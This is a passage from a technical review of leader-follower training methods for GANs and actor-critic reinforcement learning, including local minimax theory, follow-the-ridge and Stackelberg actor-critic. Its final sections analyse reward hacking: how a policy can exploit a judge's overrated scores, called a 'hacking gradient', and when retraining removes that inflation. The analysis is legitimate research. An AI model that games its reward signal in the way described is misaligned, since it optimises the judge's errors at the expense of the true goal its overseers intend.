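The effect of regularization, which constrains how the discriminator can learn, is harder to compare with that of unrolling. *Decomposed Adversarial Learned Inference* (2020) reports that a GAN with spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, found all 25 grid clusters, and 67.8% of its samples were high quality. The paper compares this with 16% for the unrolled GAN, but that figure comes from an earlier experiment by Srivastava and colleagues.

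Baselines on these toy problems vary too much for such a comparison to be strong evidence. Srivastava and colleagues' ordinary GAN found 3.3 grid clusters with 0.5% high-quality samples, while the ordinary GAN in *PacGAN* found 17.3 clusters with 94.8%, using different networks and training settings. *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (2020) reports that an unrolled GAN found all eight ring clusters but produced only 14.4% high-quality samples on the grid. Its figure for an ordinary GAN is the same 94.8% as in *PacGAN*, so the unrolled and ordinary results may come from different set-ups. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary GAN can recover all 25 grid clusters with suitable settings.

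Surveys describe unrolling as one early remedy among many. *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jabbar, Li and Omar, 2020) lists it with gradient penalties, normalization, label smoothing and about a dozen other techniques. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) covers it just before spectral normalization, which it describes as computationally efficient and easy to add to existing methods. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) includes it among the remedies for mode collapse and presents regularization as a way to help convergence. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) places it before Wasserstein GANs, which changed the distance that the discriminator estimates.

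These surveys do not measure how often anyone uses unrolling, and they predate the GAN work of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether current systems unroll their discriminators. The tests from 2016 to 2020 give little reason to expect that they do. Full unrolling helped most on small networks with weak or lagging discriminators, and it needed too much memory for the larger CIFAR-10 networks that Chavdarova and colleagues used.

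## Follow-the-ridge and the points where sequential training settles

Unrolling can stop a generator from circling, at least on small problems, but it doesn't determine which points the two players should end up at. Early work on GANs mostly looked for Nash equilibria. In 2019 two groups argued for a different target, because a GAN's discriminator responds to the generator instead of moving at the same time.

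Their definitions are easiest to follow in a zero-sum game with a single function f(x, y). The leader chooses x to make f small, and the follower chooses y to make it large. In a zero-sum GAN, x is the generator's parameters θ, y is the discriminator's parameters φ, and f is minus the discriminator's loss L. The follower's best response to x is y*(x).

### Local Nash points and local minimax points

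At a local Nash point, neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays still. Both gradients are zero there, and f does not curve upward in any of the follower's directions (∇²yy f ≤ 0) or downward in any of the leader's (∇²xx f ≥ 0). Any point with zero gradients where both inequalities are strict is a local Nash point.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, weakened the leader's half of this definition. At a local minimax point (x*, y*), the leader's choice only has to be a local best once the follower has responded. For every small enough distance δ, and all x and y within δ of the point,

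f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′)

where the maximum runs over every y′ within a distance h(δ) of y*, and h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. The follower may therefore move farther than the leader, but still only locally.

The second-derivative test changes accordingly. The leader's own curvature gives way to the curvature of f(x, y*(x)):

C = ∇²xx f − ∇²xy f (∇²yy f)⁻¹ ∇²yx f

A point with zero gradients is a local minimax point if C is positive definite and ∇²yy f is negative definite, meaning that f curves downward in every direction the follower could move. Because ∇²yy f is negative definite, subtracting the second term can only raise C above ∇²xx f. The follower's response adds curvature even though its first-order effect, the reaction term, is zero. Jin and colleagues prove that every local Nash point is also a local minimax point.

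The converse fails for f = −3x² + 4xy − y². The follower's best response is y = 2x, so the leader minimizes x² and should choose x = 0, which makes the follower choose y = 0. The leader's curvature at (0, 0) is −6, so with y fixed at 0 the leader would gain by moving in either direction, and (0, 0) is not a Nash point. It is still a local minimax point, because the follower's curvature of −2 is negative and C = −6 + 16/2 = 2 is positive.

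Some games have no local Nash point. For example, f = sin(x + y) always has the same curvature in both players' variables, whereas a local Nash point would need positive curvature in the leader's variable and negative curvature in the follower's. Every point with x + y = π/2 is still a local minimax point, because the follower can return the sine to 1 whatever the leader does. These results assume that neither player randomizes. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that a finite game always has an equilibrium if players can randomize, but researchers usually treat a GAN as a game over infinitely many weight settings.

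A game may also have no local minimax points, and the leader's best overall choice need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues give the example f = 0.2xy − cos y. If y ranges from −π to π, the follower picks π when x is positive and −π when x is negative, so the leader's loss is 1 + 0.2π|x|, which is smallest at x = 0. The gradient in x is not zero there, so a method that stops only where gradients vanish will miss it. The local theory also assumes that a small move by the leader produces a small adjustment by the follower, but a judge retrained from scratch might end up with quite different weights.

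Fiez and colleagues independently developed a version for general-sum games, in which the leader tries to minimize a cost f and the follower tries to minimize a separate cost g. They define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where the follower's gradient is zero, the total derivative of the leader's cost is zero, and the second total derivative of the leader's cost is positive definite. This definition implicitly requires the follower's Hessian to be invertible, as Jin and colleagues note. In a zero-sum game, such an equilibrium then coincides with a strict local minimax point.

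The follower may be worse off at such a point than at a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues give an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The leading firm's profit rises from about 940 at the Nash equilibrium to 1,058, while the follower's falls from about 1,133 to 676.

### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the problem also arises in standard GAN formulations. If a generator can reproduce the data exactly, that generator and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium, but in practice regularization often prevents an exact match. Their theorem assumes normally distributed data with a standard deviation above 1 and a linear generator, regularized so that its samples cannot spread more widely than its input noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. Under these conditions, the original GAN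 with an unrestricted discriminator has no Nash equilibrium. The same is true of two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, though for one of them the theorem covers only the one-dimensional case.

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives each sample a score whose slope cannot exceed 1. It tries to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, and the generator tries to close it. The generator's closest match to the data is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real samples lie farther from 0 on average, so scoring each sample by its distance from 0 is a best response. Against that fixed discriminator, the generator gains by shifting all its samples to one side, even though this worsens the match. The best generator therefore fails the Nash condition, as (0, 0) does in the worked example, because only the follower's response keeps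 the leader from gaining by moving away.

The best Wasserstein generator does belong to a Nash equilibrium if the theorem's conditions are changed so that the data are narrower than the noise and regularization keeps the generator from being narrower than the noise.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard GANs on MNIST digits and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium the generator could not have improved its objective, but in all six runs the objective improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality. The end points were therefore not Nash equilibria. The test does not show that they were local minimax points, and training might not have settled at all.

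They proposed scoring the generator against a discriminator that can move away from its current setting, subject to a penalty that grows with the squared distance. This "proximal" objective resembles unrolling, but it limits the discriminator's response with a penalty instead of a fixed number of steps. For Wasserstein GANs, they proved that the best generator is part of an equilibrium of the new game. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022), which studies a narrower class of GANs, calls it an open problem why training can do well at points that are not Nash equilibria.

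### Staying on the ridge

The curve y = y*(x) is a ridge of f because the follower is at a local maximum at every point along it. In the worked example, the ridge is the line y = 2x. Suppose both players start on it at (1, 2), with a learning rate of 0.1. The leader's gradient is 2, which equals the slope of x² at x = 1, as Danskin's theorem implies, and the follower's gradient is zero. Ordinary gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows its own gradient, therefore moves to (0.8, 2).

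That point is off the ridge, because the follower's best response to 0.8 is 1.6. The leader's next gradient is 3.2, twice the true slope. The leader reaches x = 0 on the third step with y still at 1.73, moves to −0.69 on the fourth, and is at −14.4 by the tenth. If both players use the same learning rate, lowering it only delays the divergence. Small steps would converge if the follower learned more than three times as fast as the leader.

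Wang and colleagues keep the leader's step and correct the follower's. Their algorithm, follow-the-ridge, makes these updates:

x ← x − ηx ∇x f

y ← y + ηy ∇y f + ηx (∇²yy f)⁻¹ ∇²yx f ∇x f

The added term estimates how far the best response moves when the leader takes its step. In the example it equals −0.4, so the players move from (1, 2) to (0.8, 1.6), which is on the ridge. Every later step brings them 20% closer to (0, 0).

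Their main theorem states that, with suitable learning rates, every strictly stable resting point of follow-the-ridge is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is a stable resting point. The proof looks at the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how one update changes a small displacement from a resting point. Training returns to the point if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. If one measures the follower's position by its distance from the ridge, the Jacobian becomes block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of two separate matrices:

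I − ηx C and I + ηy ∇²yy f

With small enough learning rates, the eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian are all below 1 exactly when C is positive definite and ∇²yy f is negative definite. These are the conditions for a strict local minimax point. The theorem assumes that ∇²yy f is invertible. It is also local, so it doesn't guarantee that training from a distant starting point will reach any resting point.

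Both matrices are symmetric, so the eigenvalues are real. Complex eigenvalues make gradient descent-ascent spiral around a resting point and limit how much it gains from momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Follow-the-ridge can therefore use ordinary positive momentum. If κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, momentum increases the fraction of the remaining distance covered per step from the order of 1/κ² to 1/κ. On a four-variable quadratic game, gradient descent-ascent diverged when the players learned at equal rates, and its best run without momentum used a follower learning rate 20 times the leader's.

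### Correcting the leader or the follower

Fiez and colleagues instead give the leader the total derivative and leave the follower's gradient unchanged. In the worked example, the total derivative is 2x, regardless of y. The players still leave the ridge when they move from (1, 2) to (0.8, 2), but the leader's next gradient is 1.6 instead of 3.2, and the follower catches up through its own updates. At a resting point of a zero-sum game, both methods have the same eigenvalues, so they settle at the same points.

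The methods differ in general-sum games, where follow-the-ridge uses both corrections, with the leader following the total derivative and the follower adding the ridge term computed from it. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact correspondence with local Stackelberg equilibria still holds. Fiez and colleagues prove convergence when the leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's, but acknowledge that in a general-sum game their dynamics may settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

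A small game shows how the second correction can matter. Let the leader's cost be 1.5x² − 2y² and the follower's be xy − y²/2. At (0, 0) the follower's cost is at its maximum over y, since moving y either way lowers it. With both learning rates at 0.1, the leader-only correction still converges to (0, 0) from nearby, with small displacements shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per step in the long run. Under follow-the-ridge they grow by a factor of 1.1. The leader-only method also escapes if the follower learns more than three times as fast as the leader, which is why the method relies on a faster learning rate for the follower.

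| Method | Leader's step | Follower's step | Where it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | Own gradient | Own gradient | Misses some local minimax points, accepts some others |
| Fiez and colleagues | Total derivative | Own gradient | Zero-sum: Stackelberg points only; general-sum: sometimes others |
| Follow-the-ridge, zero-sum | Own gradient | Own gradient plus ridge term | Local minimax points only |
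| Follow-the-ridge, general-sum | Total derivative | Own gradient plus ridge term | Local Stackelberg points only |

### Tests on small games and GANs

Wang and colleagues compared follow-the-ridge with five other methods on three two-variable games. On one of these, the worked example, gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and an "optimistic" method that also uses the previous gradient all diverged, while follow-the-ridge and two methods that modify the gradients using second derivatives converged. In another, f = 3x² + y² + 4xy, the origin is the follower's worst point, and every method except follow-the-ridge converged to it. The third game was a more complicated function with a local minimax point at the origin. Only follow-the-ridge reached it, and the others apparently cycled around it.

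They then trained small GANs with the zero-sum loss. The data came from three narrow clusters on a line, at −4, 0 and 4, and each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Gradient descent-ascent and extragradient missed clusters and did not converge. Consensus optimization, which penalizes large gradients, found all three clusters but had not converged after 50,000 steps. Follow-the-ridge found all three, its gradients vanished, and its discriminator ended up giving every input the same output. It also recovered the clusters when it started from networks that gradient descent-ascent had trained badly. At the end, the computed eigenvalues of C were all non-negative and those of ∇²yy f all non-positive, as a local minimax point requires.

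The neural-network version differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It approximates the discriminator's inverse Hessian with five or ten steps of the conjugate gradient method, adds damping, and drops the correction when a check suggests that the approximation is poor. A small weight penalty on the discriminator helps keep the Hessian invertible. Rescaling the gradients for each parameter also made convergence much faster. Without it, the method took 500,000 steps to converge.

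In two further tests, convergence was not a reliable sign of sample quality. On nine clusters in a plane, gradient descent-ascent covered every cluster even though neither network converged, while the gradients vanished under follow-the-ridge. On MNIST, restricted to the digits 0 and 1, follow-the-ridge reduced the gradients much faster over 100,000 steps, but Wang and colleagues found that the improvement was "not well reflected by the quality of generated samples". The gradients did not reach zero, and the researchers suspect this is because their networks could not represent the images exactly.

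Fiez and colleagues found a similar pattern on a two-dimensional mixture of clusters. Ordinary gradient training and their own method both settled at points where the leader's curvature was not positive but C was, so these points met the Stackelberg condition but not the Nash condition. Both players performed well there, but ordinary training reached these points without a reaction term, so the good performance is not in itself evidence for foresight. The new method's advantage was that it often converged at learning rates that made ordinary training cycle.

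The MNIST experiment is much smaller in scale than current image generators or language models. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes follow-the-ridge for training a generative model based on quantum systems, and derives the gradients and second derivatives that the correction needs. It relies on the 2019 convergence theorem, so its convergence guarantee also applies only to starting points near a solution.

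### What a flat discriminator proves

If a discriminator can compute any function, its best response is flat only when the generator matches the data. A flat response is weaker evidence of a match when the discriminator is limited. Fiez and colleagues trained a GAN to learn the covariance of normally distributed data, using a discriminator that could compute only quadratic functions. There, a flat discriminator means the covariances match, which is enough for the generator to match the data because it can produce only normal distributions centered on zero.

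Now suppose that the data are one-dimensional with variance 1 and the generator is flexible enough to output +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its samples would look nothing like a normal distribution, but they would have the right variance, and a quadratic discriminator's best response would be constant. The pair would also be a Nash equilibrium, since no change to the generator alters its score against a constant discriminator.

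Nothing pushes training away from such a point. When the discriminator is flat, the leader's own curvature is zero, so C depends entirely on how the follower would respond. The follower does not respond to generator changes that keep the variance at 1, so C is zero in those directions. Without further assumptions, Fiez and colleagues therefore prove only that stable points with a flat discriminator meet the necessary conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

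The neural discriminators in the cluster tests can detect far more than variance, but their weight penalty favors flat outputs, so they may miss differences too small to outweigh the penalty. They also compared the generator with the same 5,000 data points at every step, so the generator could match those points well without exactly matching the distribution they came from. The three-cluster result is convincing mainly because one can plot the generator's samples next to the data. For images, a newly trained, larger discriminator would again be a stronger check. In the ±1 example, such a discriminator would quickly learn that real samples take values the generator never produces.

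## Stackelberg actor-critic: making the actor or the critic the leader

The realism of a GAN's samples can't be measured directly, so it is hard to tell whether anticipating the discriminator's response improves the samples or only their score. In reinforcement learning, the environment provides the true reward, which can be compared with the critic's estimates. Zheng and colleagues used this setting to test leader-follower training. They take an existing actor-critic algorithm, make either the actor or the critic the leader, and replace the leader's ordinary gradient with its total derivative. The rest of the algorithm, including the follower's gradient, stays the same.

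### The actor as leader

When the actor leads, the mixed derivative ∇²φθL is the hardest part of its total derivative to estimate, because the critic's loss depends on the actor in two ways. Write Q for the critic's estimate of an action's value and q for its true value under the current policy π. Changing θ changes which actions count toward the critic's loss. It also changes the correct answers, since the value of an action depends on what the actor does afterwards. The policy gradient theorem of Zheng and colleagues covers both effects:

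∇θL = E[(Q − q)² ∇θ log π(a₀|s₀) + 2(q − Q) Σ γᵗ q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Q and q without arguments are evaluated at the first state and action of an episode, and the sum is over the later steps t = 1, 2 and so on. (The factor 2 appears in the paper's proof but not in its statement of the theorem.) The first term reflects the extra weight that an action's error gets when the actor chooses it more often. The second reflects how the action's true value shifts when the actor's later behavior changes. Because φ does not affect which episodes occur, differentiating inside the average with respect to φ gives the mixed derivative.

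The result is easier to interpret when the critic estimates the value V(s) of a state instead of an action. The actor's objective is then the first reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, and the ordinary gradient covers how the first action changes both. If V is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, the reaction term is a prediction, fitted on those features, of how the next state's true value changes with θ. It therefore accounts for the actor's later actions, as far as the features can represent their effect.

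Zheng and colleagues also apply the convergence result of Fiez and colleagues to the actor and critic. Under the same learning-rate condition, the two networks converge with probability one to a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and the noise in both gradients averages to zero. Zheng and colleagues' implementation doesn't meet these conditions, because the sampled reaction term is biased. They also add a damping constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, so the actor's gradient is computed as if the critic minimized L plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖φ‖², which the real critic's loss doesn't include. Even their −θ²/5 example falls outside the theorem, because the critic's loss is flat at the point where training ends.

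### Versions with a replay buffer

Basic actor-critic discards its data after each update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) instead store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. In DDPG the actor outputs a single action μ(s) for each state, and J is the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over stored states. The critic's loss is

L = E[(Q(s, a) − r − γQ′(s′, μ(s′)))²]

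where Q′ is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. SAC uses a randomized actor, trains two critics and takes the lower of their estimates, and adds a bonus for entropy, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices random.

In both algorithms θ enters the critic's loss only through the next action, because the stored states, actions and rewards are already fixed. Zheng and colleagues can therefore differentiate the loss directly, without the policy gradient theorem. But the reaction term then covers only how the actor's next action alters the critic's target, and leaves out how new behavior would change the critic's data. In a single-step problem there is no next action, so the term would be zero. This applies to the −θ²/5 example, although Zheng and colleagues offer it as a simplified version of both DDPG and basic actor-critic.

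### The critic as leader

When the critic leads, it descends

∇φL − (∇²θφJ)ᵀ (∇²θθJ)⁻¹ ∇θL

and the actor follows its ordinary gradient. For basic actor-critic, Zheng and colleagues consider the actor the natural leader, because the critic's job is to evaluate whatever policy the actor currently has. With a replay buffer the roles are less clear, so they built both versions of DDPG and SAC. A critic that leads assumes that the actor will maximize its estimates, which resembles value-based methods such as Q-learning, where the agent simply picks the highest-rated action.

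They recommend the actor as leader in both cases because the critic usually has a well-defined best response. Its loss is a squared error, which usually curves upward around a minimum. The actor's objective is often close to linear, and a linear function has no peak. In the −θ²/5 example, J = φθ has zero second derivative in θ, so the critic-led formula is undefined. The actor's best response is θ = 1 for any positive φ and θ = −1 for any negative φ.

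A leader that follows its gradient can do badly near such a jump. In the two-by-two game analyzed by Garrido-Merchán, let p be the probability that the leader plays Up. The follower switches columns at p = 1/2, so the leader earns 3 + p below that point and 1 + p above it. The leader's best payoff, 3.5, is at the jump. But the gradient is +1 on both sides, so a leader that follows it steps past 1/2, where its payoff drops to about 1.5, and continues to p = 1, where it earns 2, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

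SAC's entropy bonus smooths out the jump because the actor's best response spreads probability across actions according to the critic's estimates, instead of putting it all on the top-rated action. The critic should therefore be a more workable leader in SAC than in DDPG. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, though, the actor-led version did better than the critic-led version every time.

A leading critic can also lower its loss without becoming more accurate. Suppose it trains only on the actor's current choices, action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 0 or 4 with equal chance. If the critic correctly rates B at 2, the actor chooses B, and the critic's average squared error is 4 because the reward is random. If the critic rates B at 0.5 instead, the actor chooses A, the critic predicts the reward exactly, and the actor's average reward falls by half. A replay buffer weakens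 this incentive because the low rating raises the critic's loss on stored examples of B. Zheng and colleagues tested critic leadership only with replay buffers, so their results do not cover the setting where this problem would be worst.

In reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, the actor does not affect the data. *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) applies a leader-follower formulation to this setting and combines it with deliberately pessimistic value estimates.

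### The gap between the critic's score and the true return

Wen and colleagues asked what an actor-critic update would need in order to follow the gradient of the true return, which they call the policy gradient. Their answer uses the critic's residual, the difference between its estimate and the estimate one step later:

δ(s, a) = r + γE[Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)

Add up the residuals along an episode, discounting each by γ per step. Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. What remains is the discounted sum of rewards minus the critic's first estimate. If R(θ) is the actor's true expected return, then

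R(θ) − J(θ, φ) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The left-hand side is score inflation with its sign reversed. The identity holds for any critic, however inaccurate, so adding the gradient of the right-hand side to the gradient of J gives the policy gradient.

The actor affects this sum through the next actions a′, at which the critic evaluates its later estimates, and through the states and actions the actor visits. Most actor-critic methods include the first effect, because they average the actor's gradient over all visited states, not just starting states, but they omit the second. Wen and colleagues prove that this omission accounts for the whole difference between the usual actor-critic gradient and the policy gradient.

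Residual Actor-Critic corrects for this by training a second critic that treats δ as a reward and estimates its discounted sum. The actor then maximizes the sum of the two critics' estimates. Suppose a one-step problem has two actions that the first critic rates at 10 and 5, but their true rewards are 6 and 7. An ordinary actor moves toward the first action. The residuals are −4 and +2, so the corrected ratings are 6 and 7, and the actor moves toward the second. In longer problems, the residual critic also discourages actions that lead to states the first critic overrates later.

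A perfect residual critic would equal q − Q, so adding it to the critic's estimate Q would give the true value q. But learning it is the same kind of problem as learning q, and the method helps only if the second network corrects errors that the first one leaves. In a small grid world called FourRoom, the sum of the two estimates was closer to the true return than the critic's estimate alone throughout training.

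The reaction term gives the same correction. Under the conditions given earlier, it equals the gradient of the residual sum when the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair. Wen and colleagues show that this remains true when the critic's update treats its target as fixed, as most implementations do. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that an actor follows real reward more closely when it anticipates the critic's response, because its gradient then discounts the value that the critic wrongly assigns to its behavior. The proof assumes a critic that can correct each value separately, which a neural network can't do.

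### What survives sampling

The sampled estimate of Wen and colleagues omits the effect of θ on which states the policy visits. Their formula then captures only the effect of θ through next actions, which the usual actor-critic gradient already contains. For a critic that stores separate values, the sampled Stackelberg update can therefore do little more than reproduce ordinary actor-critic.

Damping reduces the reaction term further. The Hessian of such a critic is diagonal, with entries proportional to how often the policy visits each state-action pair. If no pair accounts for more than 1% of visits, a damping constant of 0.5, which Wen and colleagues used throughout, removes more than 95% of the term. The update is then close to a gradient averaged over starting states only.

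Wen and colleagues' FourRoom results fit this account. The Stackelberg version performed about as well as the variant that averages over starting states, and had a lower final return than the usual variant, which averages over visited states. They attribute the lower return to the inaccurate estimate of the mixed derivative.

### A different way to invert the Hessian

Prakash and colleagues argue that earlier Stackelberg actor-critics were unstable because they used the conjugate gradient method, which loses accuracy when the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. They measured the method's error on 100 small neural networks and found that the average was well above the typical error, which suggests that it occasionally makes very large errors.

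Their algorithm, Bilevel Policy Optimization (BLPO), uses the Nyström method instead. It picks a few columns of the Hessian at random and builds an approximation from them. If C holds the chosen columns and W is the small square block where those columns meet the matching rows, the approximate inverse is

(1/α)I − (1/α²) C (W + CᵀC/α)⁻¹ Cᵀ

where α is the damping constant. The only matrix to invert is as small as W, and Prakash and colleagues used five columns. In any direction that those columns miss, the formula reduces to division by α, as if the loss had the same curvature everywhere. Gauthier and colleagues make nearly the same simplification for reward models, so it would be useful to know how much the five columns add to it.

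The method works with less damping than conjugate gradient. Prakash and colleagues set the damping constant α to 50, while Zheng and colleagues used 500 and Fiez and colleagues used 10,000 in a GAN experiment. If the solver is accurate, a direction with a curvature of 10 keeps 17% of its contribution to the reaction term when α is 50, 2% when it is 500 and 0.1% when it is 10,000.

If the critic is linear in its parameters, the method provably reaches a point satisfying the necessary conditions for a local Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time, with high probability. The proof requires that the number of columns grow with the size of the critic and that the sampling rule favor columns with large diagonal entries. The experiments instead used neural critics and five columns chosen uniformly.

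BLPO also limits the size of the correction relative to the actor's myopic gradient. If this cap applies to the reaction term alone, as the name of the setting suggests, the reaction term can cancel the myopic gradient but never reverse it. In the earlier example with the reward θ − θ²/2, an actor at θ = 1.5 has a myopic gradient of +0.25 and a reaction term of −0.75, which sum to −0.5 and move the actor back toward the peak at 1. The cap would shrink the reaction term to −0.25 and leave the actor at 1.5.

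### Does it always do at least as well?

Zheng and colleagues claim that their algorithms "always perform at least as well" as the standard versions and often do much better. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023), which uses the same damped derivative for two competing agents, gives a reason to expect this. If the follower has a unique best response, the leader does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at a Nash equilibrium. When the actor leads, however, this result applies to J, the critic's score, and only at the equilibrium, which a damped and noisy update may never reach.

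The experiments compare each modified algorithm with the one it started from, on standard simulated control tasks:

| Experiment | Starting algorithm | Damping | Runs per method | Result against the starting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, actor leads | Basic actor-critic | 0 on CartPole, 500 elsewhere | Not stated | Best version ahead on every task |
| Zheng and colleagues, actor leads | DDPG | 500 | Not stated | Ahead on every task |
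| Zheng and colleagues, critic leads | DDPG | 500 | Not stated | Ahead overall, but not on Walker2d |
| Zheng and colleagues, actor leads | SAC | 500 | Not stated | Equal or slightly ahead |
| Wen and colleagues, actor leads | SAC | 0.5 | 5 | No clear benefit |
| Wen and colleagues, residual critic | SAC | None | 5 | Learned faster on all three tasks |
| Prakash and colleagues, Nyström | PPO | 50 | 15 | Ahead on most tasks, equal on the rest |

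Zheng and colleagues tested their algorithms on OpenAI Gym, whose tasks include balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making simulated robots hop (Hopper) or walk (Walker2d). They gave both versions of each algorithm the same networks and settings. They published learning curves instead of final scores, so the sizes of the gains are hard to state precisely. On CartPole, a Stackelberg actor with one critic step per actor step beat an ordinary actor with 80. With basic actor-critic, combining the reaction term with several critic steps gave the best results on every task. Zheng and colleagues explain that a critic closer to its best response behaves more like the critic assumed in the actor's gradient.

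The critic-led result on Walker2d is an exception to the claim in their abstract, which doesn't specify who leads. Their conclusion restricts the claim to actor-led versions but strengthens it to say that these "always outperform" the originals, although they report that some were only comparable in the experiments. The gains were smallest with SAC, the strongest of their three baselines. They suggest that SAC's entropy bonus already makes the game easier for ordinary gradients, and ordinary and Stackelberg training behaved alike when they added entropy to the −θ²/5 example.

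Wen and colleagues likewise found no clear gain on Pendulum, Reacher and HalfCheetah from adding the reaction term to SAC with much lighter damping. Ten critic updates per actor update consistently improved ordinary SAC, and the residual critic improved on that. However, the residual critic needed some extra tuning. Its training on HalfCheetah was highly unstable unless they capped the residuals, and they chose a different cap for each task.

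Prakash and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the reaction term helps. They compared BLPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. BLPO learned clearly better policies on Walker2d and Hopper, and it needed less experience than PPO on both pendulum tasks. On easier tasks such as Acrobot, PPO already came close to the best possible return, which left little room for improvement. BLPO took longer to run than PPO, but the difference was smaller in more complex environments, where the simulator took up most of the time.

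The comparison with conjugate gradient is less convincing. Replacing the Nyström method with conjugate gradient made training less stable and lowered returns on some tasks, but according to the listed settings, the conjugate gradient version used no damping. Part of the instability may therefore come from the missing damping rather than the solver.

BLPO's critic also learns at four times PPO's rate and takes three or ten steps per actor update, depending on the task, so the gains could come from a better-trained critic rather than from anticipating the critic's reaction. Prakash and colleagues tested a faster critic without the extra steps, and extra critic steps without the reaction term. Each version did worse than full BLPO on some tasks, and the version with extra critic steps did not beat it on any. The comparisons used returns from the environment, not the critic's estimates, so score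 inflation cannot explain the difference.

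## When anticipating the judge amounts to pursuing the true goal

The reinforcement-learning experiments don't establish when anticipating the judge's retraining is guaranteed to bring a policy closer to its true goal. That depends on how the retrained judge's scores compare with the true value of the policy's outputs.

### Two ways to fall short

The two conditions of an honest equilibrium, no score inflation and no true loss, can each hold without the other. A judge that adds 1 to every score inflates the average by 1, but it still ranks outputs correctly and causes no true loss. True loss without inflation is more worrying. It occurred in the earlier example with the reward θ − θ²/2, where the myopic actor settled at θ = 2. The critic's estimate there was exactly right, but the reward was 0.5 below the best available.

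Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a reward model that scores an output by a weighted sum of its coordinates. True utility has a single peak. In each round the policy jumps to the output with the highest score minus a penalty that grows with output size, and the judge then takes one gradient step toward that output's true utility. Under conditions on the learning rate and the starting point, the policy never leaves the line set by the judge's initial weights, and it settles beyond the best point on that line. If the judge has no weight decay (a steady pull on its weights toward zero), its score where the policy settles equals the true utility, so retraining has removed all the inflation, but the policy still does worse than it would at the best point.

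Inflation has to be measured differently for GANs. Every generated image is fake, so a successful generator is one whose images the discriminator rates too highly. The distance between the generated and real distributions is the better measure of success, and inflation means that the discriminator underestimates this distance.

### What the case for foresight assumes

Gauthier and colleagues split each of the judge's scores into the true value and an error. The myopic gradient then has one part that raises true value and another, which they call the "hacking gradient", that moves the policy toward overrated outputs. The same split applies after retraining. Let V(θ) be the true average value of the policy's outputs and I(θ) the score inflation that remains once the judge has responded. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the leader's objective is

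F(θ) = V(θ) + I(θ)

A foresighted policy therefore pursues true value and inflation together. It follows the gradient of true value alone only if I(θ) does not change with θ. The case for foresight is that inflation can't last, because the judge will see the overrated outputs, learn what they are worth and correct its scores. That argument has five premises:

1. The judge retrains all the way to its best response.
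2. It retrains on the policy's current outputs and nothing else.
3. Its labels give the true value of those outputs.
4. It has only one best response, so the policy has something definite to anticipate.
5. That response is accurate.

The basic theory of Gauthier and colleagues assumes all of these except accuracy. In it, the judge minimizes its error relative to true utility on the policy's own outputs.

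### A case where it works exactly

The accuracy premise can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose that the judge's score is r = h(x, y) + c, where h is any model at all and c is an intercept, a constant added to every score. Developers fit the judge by squared error to the true values U of the policy's current outputs. They may penalize the parameters of h, but not c:

L = E[(h + c − U)²] + penalty on h

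At the best response, the derivative of L with respect to c is zero:

2E[h + c − U] = 0, so E[r] = E[U]

The errors of a regression with an intercept average to zero. This holds for every policy, so I(θ) is zero everywhere and F(θ) = V(θ). The total derivative, including the reaction term, is then exactly the gradient of true value. This is true even if the judge misjudges every answer, as long as its errors average to zero.

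Even when the result's conditions hold, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which leaves some true loss by design, and gradient training can stop at a local optimum of V. The guarantee does not cover a myopic policy, because inflation disappears only after the judge has responded.

A similar result holds for actor-critic methods. Wen and colleagues found that the gap between the true return and the critic's score is the discounted sum of the critic's residuals. If the critic has an unpenalized intercept and trains to convergence on data that weight each state and action by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted, the residuals average to zero and the gap disappears. This is true even if the critic is a neural network rather than a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. Training from a replay buffer invalidates the result because the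 buffer holds a different mix of states and actions.

If the judge were accurate for every output, the myopic gradient would already point in the right direction and foresight would add nothing. Foresight is therefore most useful when the judge is accurate on average but wrong about particular outputs.

### Where the guarantee breaks

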